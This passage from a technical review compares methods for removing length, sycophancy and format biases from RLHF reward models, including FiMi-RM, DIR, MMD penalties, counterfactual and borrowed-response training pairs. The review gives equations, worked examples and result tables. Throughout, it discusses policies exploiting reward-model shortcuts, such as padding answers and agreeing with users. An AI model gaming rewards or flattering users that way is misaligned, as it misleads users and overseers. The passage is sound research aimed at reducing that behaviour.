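|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The scores form a U when plotted against length. Their Pearson and rank correlations with length are both zero, even though length determines them completely, and best-of-N would keep picking responses of 100 or 500 tokens.

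Independence requires the whole distribution of scores, not just the average, to be the same at every length. Suppose short responses always score 0, while long ones score −1 or 1 with equal probability, so the average is 0 at both lengths. If half of all responses are long, each sample has a one-in-four chance of scoring 1, so best-of-8 returns a long response about 90% of the time. The scores therefore depend on length, though this dependence may be legitimate, since long answers may vary more in quality.

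### FiMi-RM: a fitted curve in place of length

FiMi-RM, the method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, penalises the correlation between the score and a learned function of length. The first of three training stages, a warm-up, uses the Bradley-Terry loss alone and produces an ordinary reward model that still has a length bias.

In the second stage, a small fitting model learns to predict the reward model's scores from length alone. It turns the token count $\ell$ into 32 numbers, much as language models encode the position of a word, and passes them through a small neural network that outputs one value, $f(\ell)$. Its loss is

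$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} = -\big|\rho\big(r(x,y),\, f(\ell(y))\big)\big|,$$

and the reward model stays fixed while the curve adapts to it.

The third stage corrects the reward model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{debiased}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \big|\rho\big(r(x,y),\, f(\ell(y))\big)\big|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and the curve now stays fixed. Training switches between the two models every eight steps.

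Both formulas use Pearson's coefficient, but $f$ can be a curve, so the penalty also captures nonlinear relationships. In the U-shaped example, the fitting model can learn the U. The scores then have a correlation of 1 with the fitted curve, although their correlation with length is 0. If $f$ can fit any curve, the correlation is zero only when the average score is the same at every length. The penalty does not equalise the spread of the scores, so it would miss the best-of-8 example.

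Alternating between refitting the bias curve and training the reward model matters because the shape of the bias can change. If the curve stayed fixed as a U, the reward model could develop a linear preference for long responses, which is uncorrelated with a symmetrical U. Regular refitting detects this change, but FiMi-RM, like ODIN, can still miss a preference for longer answers that comes from shifting all the scores for some prompts.

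On Anthropic's dialogue preference data, the fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token that matched the steep part would therefore overcorrect longer responses. Some of the steep part may not be bias, however, since a 20-token answer often leaves out something the user needs.

### FiMi-RM with best-of-N and DPO

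The FiMi-RM paper trains reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on 30,000 of these comparisons, and retrains ODIN on the same data. The chosen response was longer in 58% of the 5,000 test pairs. The table's last column is calculated from the two accuracies, assuming the rejected response was longer in the other 42%.

| Base model | Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen response is longer | Accuracy when the rejected response is longer | Pairs in which the longer response scores higher |
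|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Qwen | ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Qwen | FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Gemma | Uncorrected | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Gemma | ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| Gemma | FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

FiMi-RM scored the longer response higher about as often as the annotators chose it on Qwen, and slightly less often than they did on Gemma. ODIN retained part of the excess preference for longer responses on both models, much as it had in Chen and colleagues' own figures. With FiMi-RM, overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, from 70.1% to 69.8% on Qwen and from 66.4% to 67.3% on Gemma. Matching the annotators' rate doesn't prove that the bias is gone, because the annotators may overrate long answers themselves.

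The developers then used the scores for best-of-8 and for DPO. In the DPO runs, each reward model relabelled 8,000 existing pairs, and the developers trained a policy on the new labels. GPT-4 compared the resulting AlpacaEval answers with those of the starting model. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate and the average length in tokens.

| Base model | Reward model | Best-of-8 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
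| Qwen | Uncorrected | 68.3%, 148 | 58.6%, 254 |
| Qwen | ODIN | 71.4%, 115 | 58.9%, 244 |
| Qwen | FiMi-RM | 72.6%, 125 | 62.2%, 174 |
| Gemma | Uncorrected | 62.9%, 179 | 57.4%, 267 |
| Gemma | ODIN | 63.5%, 168 | 58.0%, 214 |
| Gemma | FiMi-RM | 66.7%, 123 | 59.5%, 189 |

The raw win rates are more persuasive than the adjusted ones. They were higher than with the uncorrected reward model in all four settings, even though the answers were shorter. With DPO on Qwen, for example, the raw rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3% while the answers lost almost a third of their length. A judge's bias towards long text would have lowered the rate. The advantage over ODIN is less certain. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 1.2-point gap for best-of-8 on Qwen is weak evidence.

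The DPO policies' average score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, also rose from 4.44 to 4.82 on Qwen and from 3.53 to 3.99 on Gemma. Accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, rose by 1.6 points for both. The result is stronger because the bias occurred naturally. But the developers measured only length bias, so the policies could have adopted a more confident tone or heavier formatting, and these tests would not have shown it. The developers also acknowledge that true human preferences may depend on length.

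### DIR: an objective from mutual information

FiMi-RM needs a numeric feature. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes DIR (Debiasing via Information optimization for RM), a method for any feature that can be labelled, including sycophancy and format.

Its basis is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

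$$I(a;b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}\right].$$

Mutual information is zero only if $a$ and $b$ are independent, so a dependence of any shape makes it positive. In the U-shaped example, length and score share 1.52 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the score.

Let $\hat c$ be the reward model's predicted choice between two responses $y$ and $\bar y$, and let $b$ be a label for the feature. DIR aims to maximise

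$$I(\hat c;\, x, y, \bar y) - \lambda\, I(\hat c;\, b).$$

The first term favours predictions that draw on the prompt and the responses. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises predictions that reveal the label. Both quantities are too hard to compute exactly with neural networks, so DIR replaces each with a bound.

For the first term, DIR uses the Barber-Agakov lower bound,

$$I(\hat c;\, x,y,\bar y) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(c \mid x,y,\bar y)\big] + H,$$

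where $q$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice $c$, and $H$ is a constant of the data. The expectation is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed. Minimising the usual loss therefore raises the bound, and this half of the objective changes nothing in ordinary training.

The second term needs an upper bound, because DIR wants to make it small. The reward model computes its prediction from the final hidden states of the two responses, so the prediction can't contain more information about $b$ than those states do. DIR trains a small classifier $q_\psi$ to predict $b$ from the difference $h$ between the two hidden states, and estimates

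$$I_{\text{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(h,b)}\big[\log q_\psi(b\mid h)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(h)p(b)}\big[\log q_\psi(b\mid h)\big].$$

CLUB (contrastive log-ratio upper bound) estimates mutual information by subtracting one average of the classifier's log-probabilities from another. The first average uses each pair's own label, and the second uses labels drawn from the whole batch. Suppose half the pairs have each label, and the classifier always gives the true label a probability of 0.9. The first average is −0.11 and the second is −1.20, so the estimate is 1.10. The true mutual information with a two-way label can't exceed 0.69, so the bound is loose. If the classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5, the two averages are equal and the estimate is zero.

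For each batch, DIR first updates the classifier to predict the label as well as possible. It then updates the reward model to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss plus $\lambda$ times the estimate. Li and colleagues print the penalty with a minus sign, which would increase the estimate, but their stated aim requires a plus. The method needs a good classifier, because the penalty does not account for patterns in the hidden states that the classifier misses, and the estimate may then no longer be an upper bound.

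The choice of label also limits what DIR can remove. Li and colleagues found exact length too hard to predict from the hidden states, so their length label records only whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. This label would not capture the U-shaped relation between length and score. Among the ten possible pairs of the five lengths, the longer response scores higher in four, lower in four and the same in two. If annotators' choices don't depend on length, a hidden state that contained only the U-shaped score would incur no penalty. Mutual information can detect any relation with the label, but a label with only two values leaves out most of the information about length.

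### DIR on a natural length bias

Li and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs. On RM-Bench, the correlation between score and length was 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 for DIR, the lowest among the methods they compared. Most of the correlation therefore remained. In a linear fit, length accounted for 28% of the variance in the ordinary model's scores and 22% in DIR's.

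They then trained policies with PPO and tested them on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy rose from 62.8% to 66.2% with DIR and to 63.9% with ALBM. About three-quarters of DIR's gain came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Accuracy on RACE, a reading comprehension test, fell by 4.5 points.

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, an LLM judge preferred the DIR policy to its starting model 54.3% of the time, and the average answer shrank from 754 to 679 tokens. The judge had instructions to value concise answers, so the shorter length may have helped. On AlpacaEval, however, a large part of the DIR policy's raw win rate still depended on long answers. It won 31.3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, but only 19.7% after adjustment for length. ALBM's policy did worse on both measures, at 26.8%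 and 10.6%.

The strength of the penalty changed the results a great deal, as the accuracies on the RM-Bench splits show:

| Setting | Hard | Normal | Easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 47.9% | 73.6% | 88.9% | 69.4% |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 64.4% | 71.3% | 74.9% | 70.2% |

At $\lambda = 10$, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy on RM-Bench shrank from 41 points to 10. Easy accuracy was still higher, so the gap had not reversed, but Li and colleagues describe this setting as overcorrection because accuracy on RewardBench dropped sharply. They used $\lambda = 1$ in their main experiments. The drop on RewardBench could mean that the penalty destroyed useful information or that style had been helping the model there, and these tests can't separate the two explanations.

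### DIR on injected biases

For the sycophancy test, Li and colleagues created the bias themselves by adding "Yes, you are right." to responses in 40% of the HelpSteer3 training pairs. They added it to the chosen response in 70% of those pairs and to the rejected response in the other 30%. At test time they added it to rejected responses and measured whether the reward model still ranked the pairs correctly. They also compared DIR with InfoRM, which compresses the reward model's hidden state without targeting any particular bias.

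| Pairs with the phrase | Reward model | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy with the phrase on the rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Ordinary | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| 40% | InfoRM | 86.3% | 87.2% |
| 40% | DIR | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| 80% | Ordinary | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| 80% | InfoRM | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| 80% | DIR | 87.2% | 86.2% |

At 40%, the injected bias was weak, separating the ordinary model's two accuracies by less than two points. At 80%, the gap was nearly seven points, and DIR reduced it to one point.

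Li and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment in which the phrase appeared in 40% of pairs but was on the rejected response 70% of the time, and the result was less favourable to DIR. If a score is independent of the phrase, adding the phrase to rejected responses at test time should not raise accuracy. DIR's accuracy was 6.5 points higher on pairs altered this way than on unaltered ones, while the ordinary model's was 2.9 points higher. The two sets of pairs seem to come from different prompts, so small gaps may be noise, but DIR does not look independent of the phrase in this setting.

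In the format test, Li and colleagues added false comparisons to 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with machine-written ratings. In each false comparison, a response in bold or in list form beat the same response without the formatting. Bold examples made up 0.7% of the training pairs and lists 1.4%. This was enough to make an ordinary reward model prefer the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. With DIR, these rates fell to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Accuracy rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points on three of the four groups in a filtered version of RewardBench and fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on the fourth.

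These results don't establish that DIR removes natural format bias. When Li and colleagues left out the false comparisons, an ordinary model preferred bold 49.0% of the time and lists 52.5%, so the original data had given it almost no format bias for DIR to correct. DIR removed nearly all of an injected preference for bold text, but only about an eighth of the natural correlation with length.

Injected biases are probably easier to remove than natural ones. Researchers know which responses contain an added phrase, so the classifier gets perfect labels, and a fixed string leaves a simple trace in the hidden state. Natural sycophancy has no fixed wording and depends on what the user believes and whether the belief is true. A response can also flatter a user without saying that the user is right. A reward model could therefore learn to ignore the added four-word phrase without becoming less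 sycophantic.

Li and colleagues did measure two biases together. They added one penalty for length and another for the phrase, each with its own classifier. With the phrase in 40% of pairs, the results were:

| Penalties | Correlation with length | Accuracy with the phrase on the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 82.6% |
| Length only | 0.424 | not reported |
| Phrase only | not reported | 88.6% |
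| Both | 0.445 | 84.4% |

The combined version improved on the ordinary model for both features, but by less than each penalty achieved alone. The two missing figures could reveal bias substitution by showing whether a penalty on length makes the reward model more sensitive to the phrase, or a penalty on the phrase makes it more sensitive to length. The tests of the PPO policies also did not measure sycophancy, confidence or format.

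### The maximum mean discrepancy penalty

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, started from a causal definition of an unbiased score. Let $Z$ be a spurious feature such as length, and let $T(z)$ be the prompt and response as they would have been if the feature had the value $z$. A reward model is counterfactually invariant if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

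For length, this means a response's score would not change if the response were longer or shorter and everything that length does not influence stayed the same. Training on this definition directly would require both versions of each response. Wang and colleagues consider such pairs very hard to produce, because shortening a response from 100 words to 50 normally changes its content too. They therefore penalise a statistical consequence of invariance that they can check on ordinary data.

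Causal Reward Modeling uses a diagram of how the data arise. The diagram divides a response into parts that the feature influences and a part that it does not, and the method assumes that the uninfluenced part is independent of the feature. An invariant score can depend only on the uninfluenced part, so it is also independent of the feature.

To enforce this, the method sorts responses into bins by length and compares the distributions of scores in every two bins. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

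$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are scores from one bin, $b$ and $b'$ are scores from the other, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two scores are. If scores are as similar across the bins as within them, the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, this happens only when the two distributions are identical. The full loss is

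$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}),$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$.

The MMD detects differences that a fitted curve cannot. In the earlier example, short responses always scored 0 and long ones scored −1 or 1. The averages match, so FiMi-RM's penalty is zero, but with the kernel $e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$ the squared MMD is 0.35. The MMD can still miss a difference if the bins are too wide. In the U-shaped example, two bins split at 300 tokens would both contain the scores 1 and 4, so the MMD penalty would be zero.

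### Why independence is only a necessary condition

Even a perfect MMD penalty would not guarantee counterfactual invariance, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to short and long versions of equally good answers:

| Prompt | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an explanation | −1 | 1 |
| Asks for a single fact | 1 | −1 |

If both kinds of prompt are equally common, half the short answers score −1 and half score 1, and the same is true of the long answers. The two distributions are identical, so the MMD is zero, but the score is not invariant to length, because changing the length of any answer changes its score by two points. Best-of-N would choose by length every time. Some of this dependence on length may be desirable, and ALBM's prompt weights exist to allow it.

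The penalty can also apply to a model that scores responses only on quality. Suppose 70% of the responses in the long bin are chosen, compared with 30% in the short bin, because the longer responses really are better. A perfect reward model that gives every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0 will have different score distributions in the two bins, so the penalty pushes it to score good long responses lower or bad short responses higher. Li and colleagues similarly object that matching distributions can over-constrain the reward model and distort its scores.

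Wang and colleagues also tested a conditional version, which compares chosen responses only with chosen ones and rejected responses only with rejected ones. In the example, every chosen response scores 1 in both bins, so the penalty is zero. The conditional version lets length carry more information about quality, but it would still not account for the dependence on the kind of prompt.

Wang and colleagues report that the penalty reduced four biases: sycophancy, length bias, discrimination between demographic groups, and concept bias, in which a model relies on an irrelevant topic as a shortcut. Because they tested each bias on a separate dataset, we can't tell whether removing one strengthens another in the same model.

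The sycophancy data were partly artificial. Each prompt contained a question and the user's tentative answer. The phrase "Yes, you are right." appeared in the chosen response with 80% probability and otherwise in the rejected one. In Wang and colleagues' template, the user's answer was always correct, so the phrase was true. Learning to ignore the phrase is different from learning to avoid the most important natural failure, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong.

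### Ye et al.'s method: several shortcuts together

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) tried to correct for several features of natural preference data at once. They call their method PRISM, but an unrelated method for verifiers has the same name, so "Ye et al.'s method" is clearer.

For each shortcut $j$, a function $\Phi_j$ gives the response a value, such as its length or a sycophancy rating. A kernel then measures how similar the chosen and rejected responses are:

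$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(x,y_c) - \Phi_j(x,y_r)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right).$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and sum to one, and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. $K$ is 1 when the two responses match on every shortcut and close to 0 when they differ greatly on all of them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho(r,\Phi_j)^2.$$

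Subtracting $\lambda_1 K$ means that the chosen response needs a larger lead to reach the same loss when the two responses have similar shortcut values. The shortcuts can't explain the annotator's choice in those pairs, so the reward model has to rely on other features. The effect is small at the settings Ye and colleagues used, where $\lambda_1$ never exceeded 0.1. If the chosen response already leads by one point, even a perfect match on every shortcut increases the gradient by only about 7%.

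The other term penalises the squared Pearson correlation between the score and each shortcut over a batch. The method draws on a theory of kernels that do not change when their inputs are transformed, for example by lengthening a response. But this penalty has the same weaknesses as ODIN's length term, because it measures only linear relations in pooled data.

Ye and colleagues computed length and lexical diversity (the share of distinct words) directly, and used GPT-4o to rate sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. Helpfulness is an odd choice for a shortcut, because it is part of what a reward model should measure. A strong penalty on its correlation with the score would make the reward model worse, although $\lambda_2$ stayed at or below 0.1.

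The reward model reached 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary model from the project that assembled the training data. On RM-Bench, its scores were almost uncorrelated with length, tone and sycophancy, whereas an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and noticeably with the other two.

The RM-Bench accuracies cast doubt on how much those correlations mean. The model scored 90.6% on Easy, 76.3% on Normal and 46.9% on Hard, which is still below chance. The 44-point gap between Easy and Hard is slightly larger than the 42-point gap of Skywork's 2024 reward model. DIR at $\lambda = 1$ had nearly the same gap, 41 points, with a length correlation of 0.468. Ye et al.'s method therefore removed the pooled correlation, but the model still preferred elaborate responses to the same prompt. The loophole in pooled correlations would produce this failure,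 although the splits vary Markdown and content as well as length.

Ye and colleagues also built policies from Gemma-2-9B with best-of-8 and DPO. On AlpacaEval, these had higher win rates than policies based on an ordinary reward model or ODIN, with moderate answer lengths. The policy tests recorded only win rates and length, and the correlation analysis of the reward model covered only features that Ye and colleagues already treated as shortcuts. They acknowledge that the method depends on knowing the relevant shortcuts in advance. They did not extract confidence, so the training would not have penalised a shift towards confident wording, and the tests would not have measured it.

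### Ng et al.'s guarantee

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, asked when the unbiased part of a response can be recovered. They assume that hidden factors generate each text. The spurious factors $Z_S$ depend on a measured feature $S$, such as length, and the bias-free factors $Z_C$ are independent of it. If training can recover $Z_C$, a reward model given only $Z_C$ cannot use the spurious factors.

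Their first theorem covers the case where $S$ is known. It assumes that a reversible function turns the factors into the text, and that any event that depends on the spurious factors has different probabilities under at least two values of $S$. Under these assumptions, a model that reproduces the true distribution of the data recovers $Z_C$ up to a reversible transformation, so the learned numbers contain the same information as $Z_C$ and nothing from $Z_S$.

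The objection that length carries information also applies to this guarantee. Ng and colleagues define the bias-free factors as those independent of $S$. If $S$ is length and thoroughness tends to increase with it, thoroughness belongs to $Z_S$ by definition, and the method discards it along with the padding.

The second theorem needs no measured feature. It uses several human labelers, each of whom bases judgements on some subset of the factors. If one labeler relies on factors 1 to 4 and another on factors 3 to 5, they share factors 3 and 4. Ng and colleagues prove that training can recover the shared factors if

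- each labeler's reward is a linear function of the factors that the labeler uses, plus independent noise;
- the distribution of the rewards determines its own parameters, as a normal distribution does;
- the factors vary enough across responses to span every dimension;
- the labelers' weightings also vary enough to span every dimension, including within each subset of factors.

For the shared factors to be the bias-free ones, every labeler must also use all of the bias-free factors, and no spurious factor may influence every labeler. The method can separate out an individual labeler's quirks, but if all labelers favour long or confident answers, it can't distinguish that preference from a true standard of quality. This is a serious restriction, because the biases that most concern developers are widespread among annotators.

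The practical method covers only the case where the feature is known. An encoder compresses each text into two sets of numbers, meant to represent $Z_C$ and $Z_S$, and a decoder reconstructs the text from them. The loss includes a penalty on dependence between the first set and $S$, measured by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel measure. In theory, with unlimited data, reproducing the data distribution makes this penalty unnecessary, but Ng and colleagues found that it helped with limited samples. A small network then learns a reward from the first set with the Bradley-Terry loss. On synthetic data with known factors, the average $R^2$ between true and recovered factors was 0.83, where 1 is perfect recovery.

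They also retested Causal Reward Modeling, using small reward models built on BERT, an older language model. In the sycophancy test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." accompanied correct answers more often in training than in most of the test sets. In the concept test, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size in training, and the test sets weakened or removed this link. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy over all test sets.

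| Reward model | Sycophancy | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Causal Reward Modeling | 54% | 34% |
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

Causal Reward Modeling helped a little in both tests, but its accuracy on concept bias stayed well below that of random scoring, so the model still relied heavily on the shortcut. Ng and colleagues' method did much better, though its accuracy was only 60% to 63%. The comparison might differ for larger reward models.

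In both text experiments, Ng and colleagues built a correlation into the data and measured only that bias. They did not test a natural bias or train a policy on the scores, so it is unknown whether the recovered factors would stay free of the feature once a policy wrote responses unlike those in the training data.

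## Counterfactual training pairs

The objectives described so far add a term to the loss or an output to the network. Developers can also keep the usual loss and change the pairs it acts on. The earlier OpenAssistant example follows a general rule. If a reward model can detect only one feature, and the response with that feature wins a share $p$ of the pairs, the loss is lowest when the feature adds

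$$w=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

points to the score. A feature that wins 60% of its pairs earns a bonus of 0.41 points, and one that wins 40% incurs a penalty of the same size. At 50% the feature has no effect, so the ordinary loss works as a de-biasing objective if developers can bring $p$ to one half. Most methods do this with counterfactual pairs, which show the reward model what would have won if the feature had been different. Developers of LLM judges use bias-aware data in a similar way.

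### Dropping pairs to balance length

The simplest method adds nothing and only discards pairs. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, sorted pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, in bins of 10 tokens. They then dropped pairs until the longer response won half the time in each bin. (Patterning, a later method, reweights existing pairs instead.)

The table gives each reward model's accuracy and its within-prompt correlation between score and length, measured on eight responses per prompt. The last column is for a different method, which uses responses from other prompts.

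| Dataset | Ordinary | Length-balanced | With borrowed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5%, 0.72 | 52.6%, −0.13 | 62.5%, 0.35 |
| Stack Exchange | 70%, 0.55 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 72.6%, 0.37 |
| RLCD | 80%, 0.67 | 73.1%, 0.62 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the length bias but also nearly everything else the model had learned. The balanced model was less accurate than always picking the longer response, which would have been right 55.7% of the time. On RLCD, a set of dialogues in which a language model wrote both the good and the bad responses on instruction, balancing barely changed the correlation between length and reward. Length no longer predicted the winner in the balanced data, but features that tend to accompany length, such as detail, may still have predicted it.

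Balancing can also create a bias where there was none. Suppose annotators pick the better response 80% of the time, whatever its length, and the better response is the longer one in 600 of 900 pairs. The longer response wins 540 pairs and the shorter one wins 360, so balancing discards 180 of the pairs the longer response won.

| Better response | Longer response wins | Wins left after balancing | Shorter response wins | Better response's win rate, before and after |
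|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 480 | 320 | 120 | 80%, 73% |
| Shorter | 60 | 40 | 240 | 80%, 86% |

A reward model that could always identify the better response would fit the balanced data best by subtracting 0.41 points from the longer response's score. It would then penalise length even though the annotators had no length bias. A similar effect may explain why the correlations on WebGPT and Stack Exchange ended up slightly negative.

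Balancing worked well in one case, Stack Exchange. A policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model, and simulated annotators preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing produced a policy that won only 44% of comparisons, and in Bu and colleagues' later test on WebGPT, length-balanced data did worse than no correction.

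### Borrowing responses from other prompts

For the last column of the first table, Singhal and colleagues paired the rejected response to one prompt with the chosen response to a different prompt. The rejected response is preferred in the new pair because it is at least on topic. Chosen responses tend to be longer, so the preferred response in many of these pairs is the shorter one. The reward model's correlation with length fell on all three datasets without any loss of accuracy, but the policies' answers didn't always get shorter. On RLCD they averaged 112 tokens, compared with 94 under the ordinary reward model, even though the reward model's correlation with length had dropped by a third.

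Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024; not the RM-Bench group) turned borrowing into a general method in *RRM*, short for robust reward model. Its causal graph starts from a prompt and two responses. The prompt and responses together determine a contextual signal, which is how much better one response meets the prompt than the other. The responses alone determine an artifact, such as a difference in length or formatting. Ordinary preference data cannot always show whether the label depends on the signal or the artifact, because the two can vary together. A borrowed response separates them because it keeps its length and formatting but no longer answers the prompt.

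RRM shuffles the dataset twice, so each prompt gets its own two responses plus four borrowed from other prompts. These six responses make 15 pairs, including the original. In eight of the others, an on-topic response is preferred to a borrowed one. In the remaining six, both responses are off topic and the pair is labeled a tie. In an invented example, the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?", the original chosen response is "**Ten minutes for a firm yolk**", and the original rejected response is "Until it is done".

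| Kind of pair | Prompt | Responses | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-topic against borrowed | How long should I boil an egg? | "Until it is done" and "**The capital of Peru is Lima**" | The egg answer wins |
| Both borrowed | How long should I boil an egg? | "**The capital of Peru is Lima**" and "Jane Austen wrote it" | Tie |

Every response wins four of the new decided pairs, all under its own prompt, and loses four under other prompts. Any feature of the text alone therefore appears equally often on winners and losers in these pairs. In one test, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses. Where only one response in an original pair had the phrase, that response always won. Once the eight new pairs join each original one, the response with the phrase wins about 56% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of only 0.23 points.

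Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and added to the training set only those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. About a third qualified, which brought the total from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. This filter favours pairs in which the artifact misled the ordinary model, so it can push $p$ below one half. In the final data, chosen responses were on average slightly shorter than rejected ones.

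On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Chat Hard, the category with the most deceptive pairs, gained 14 points, while Reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. Another possible cause is that the new pairs reward a wrong solution for being on topic and contain no information about correctness. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) later rebuilt RRM on a different dataset, and Reasoning accuracy rose in five of six configurations and fell in one.

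The policy results come from DPO on Gemma-2-9B, with each reward model labelling the pairs. AlpacaEval compared the policies with GPT-4.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

Most of the 19-point rise in the length-controlled rate comes from the adjustment for length, since the raw rate rose by only two points. Still, the RRM policy matched or beat the ordinary one with answers that were 29% shorter. The ties contributed almost nothing. In best-of-N, the selected answers averaged 1,770 characters at both N = 8 and N = 64, so stronger selection did not make them longer.

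The design of the pairs doesn't guarantee gains this large. None of the new pairs compares two on-topic answers, which is the only comparison that matters in best-of-N or GRPO. A reward model could give every off-topic response 0, a short on-topic answer 7 and an equally good long one 8. The loss on each new decided pair would be below 0.001 and the loss on each tie would be at its minimum, yet the model would still score the longer answer higher every time. These scores are a counterexample to Liu and colleagues' proposition that training on the augmented data removes the causal link from artifact to label. RRM seems to work in practice because a network that learns to discount length in off-topic comparisons tends to discount it elsewhere.

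The method also treats anything independent of the prompt as an artifact, but Liu and colleagues point out that safety is partly independent of the prompt. A rejected response may be unsafe, and RRM will still label it the winner over a harmless borrowed response. RRM can also label a safe and an unsafe response as tied. They propose filtering such pairs with a safety model.

### Pairs that differ only in length or only in content

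To train on comparisons between on-topic answers, developers have to write new answers. Kim and colleagues, who found that ODIN performed poorly when they retested it, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses from 50,000 pairs in which the chosen response was clearly longer. They instructed it to change the length but keep the meaning in one set of rewrites, and to change the content but keep about the same length in another. The examples below come from a response about a musician's albums.

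| Kind of rewrite | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, new length | "You're right, it was his fourth studio album" | "You're absolutely right, it is indeed true that it was his fourth studio album" |
| Same length, new content | "You're right, it was his fourth studio album" | "You're correct, it was his fifth studio album" |

Kim and colleagues first use the same-content rewrites to test for length bias. Suppose a reward model prefers response A to a shorter response B, but prefers B after GPT-4o-mini cuts A to B's length. The rewrite has then flipped the model's preference. Kim and colleagues count a pair as length-biased when more than half of its rewrites cause a flip, and 47% of the pairs did.

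For those pairs, the training data compare the shortened A with B, with B labeled the winner. They also compare original responses with same-length rewrites, with the original labeled the winner. The loss is a variant of the usual ranking loss that stops changing the scores once the winner leads by 0.5 points.

The labels for the shortened pairs are questionable. Annotators chose the longer response in all 50,000 original pairs, and the new labels reverse that choice based on the reward model's own scores. If the longer response, A, was better because it contained more, and the rewrite cut some of that content, then B scoring higher after the rewrite is not evidence of length bias in the original comparison. Such labels could teach a reward model to undervalue thorough answers.

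The main test is the Chatbot Arena test from the ODIN retest, which Kim and colleagues call length-controlled accuracy. It cannot detect overcorrection because it includes only pairs in which voters preferred the shorter response, so a reward model that always picked the shorter response would score 100%. To detect overcorrection, researchers would also need to measure accuracy on pairs in which voters preferred the longer response.

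The fully retrained models reached 49.3% and 50.8% on this test, up from 24.9% for the uncorrected model. These results rule out a strong preference for longer responses, but random scoring would produce them too. The RewardBench results are also consistent with random scoring. The better of the two models averaged 50.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. A version that changed only a small set of added weights kept its chat accuracy, but its length-controlled accuracy stayed at 24.8%.

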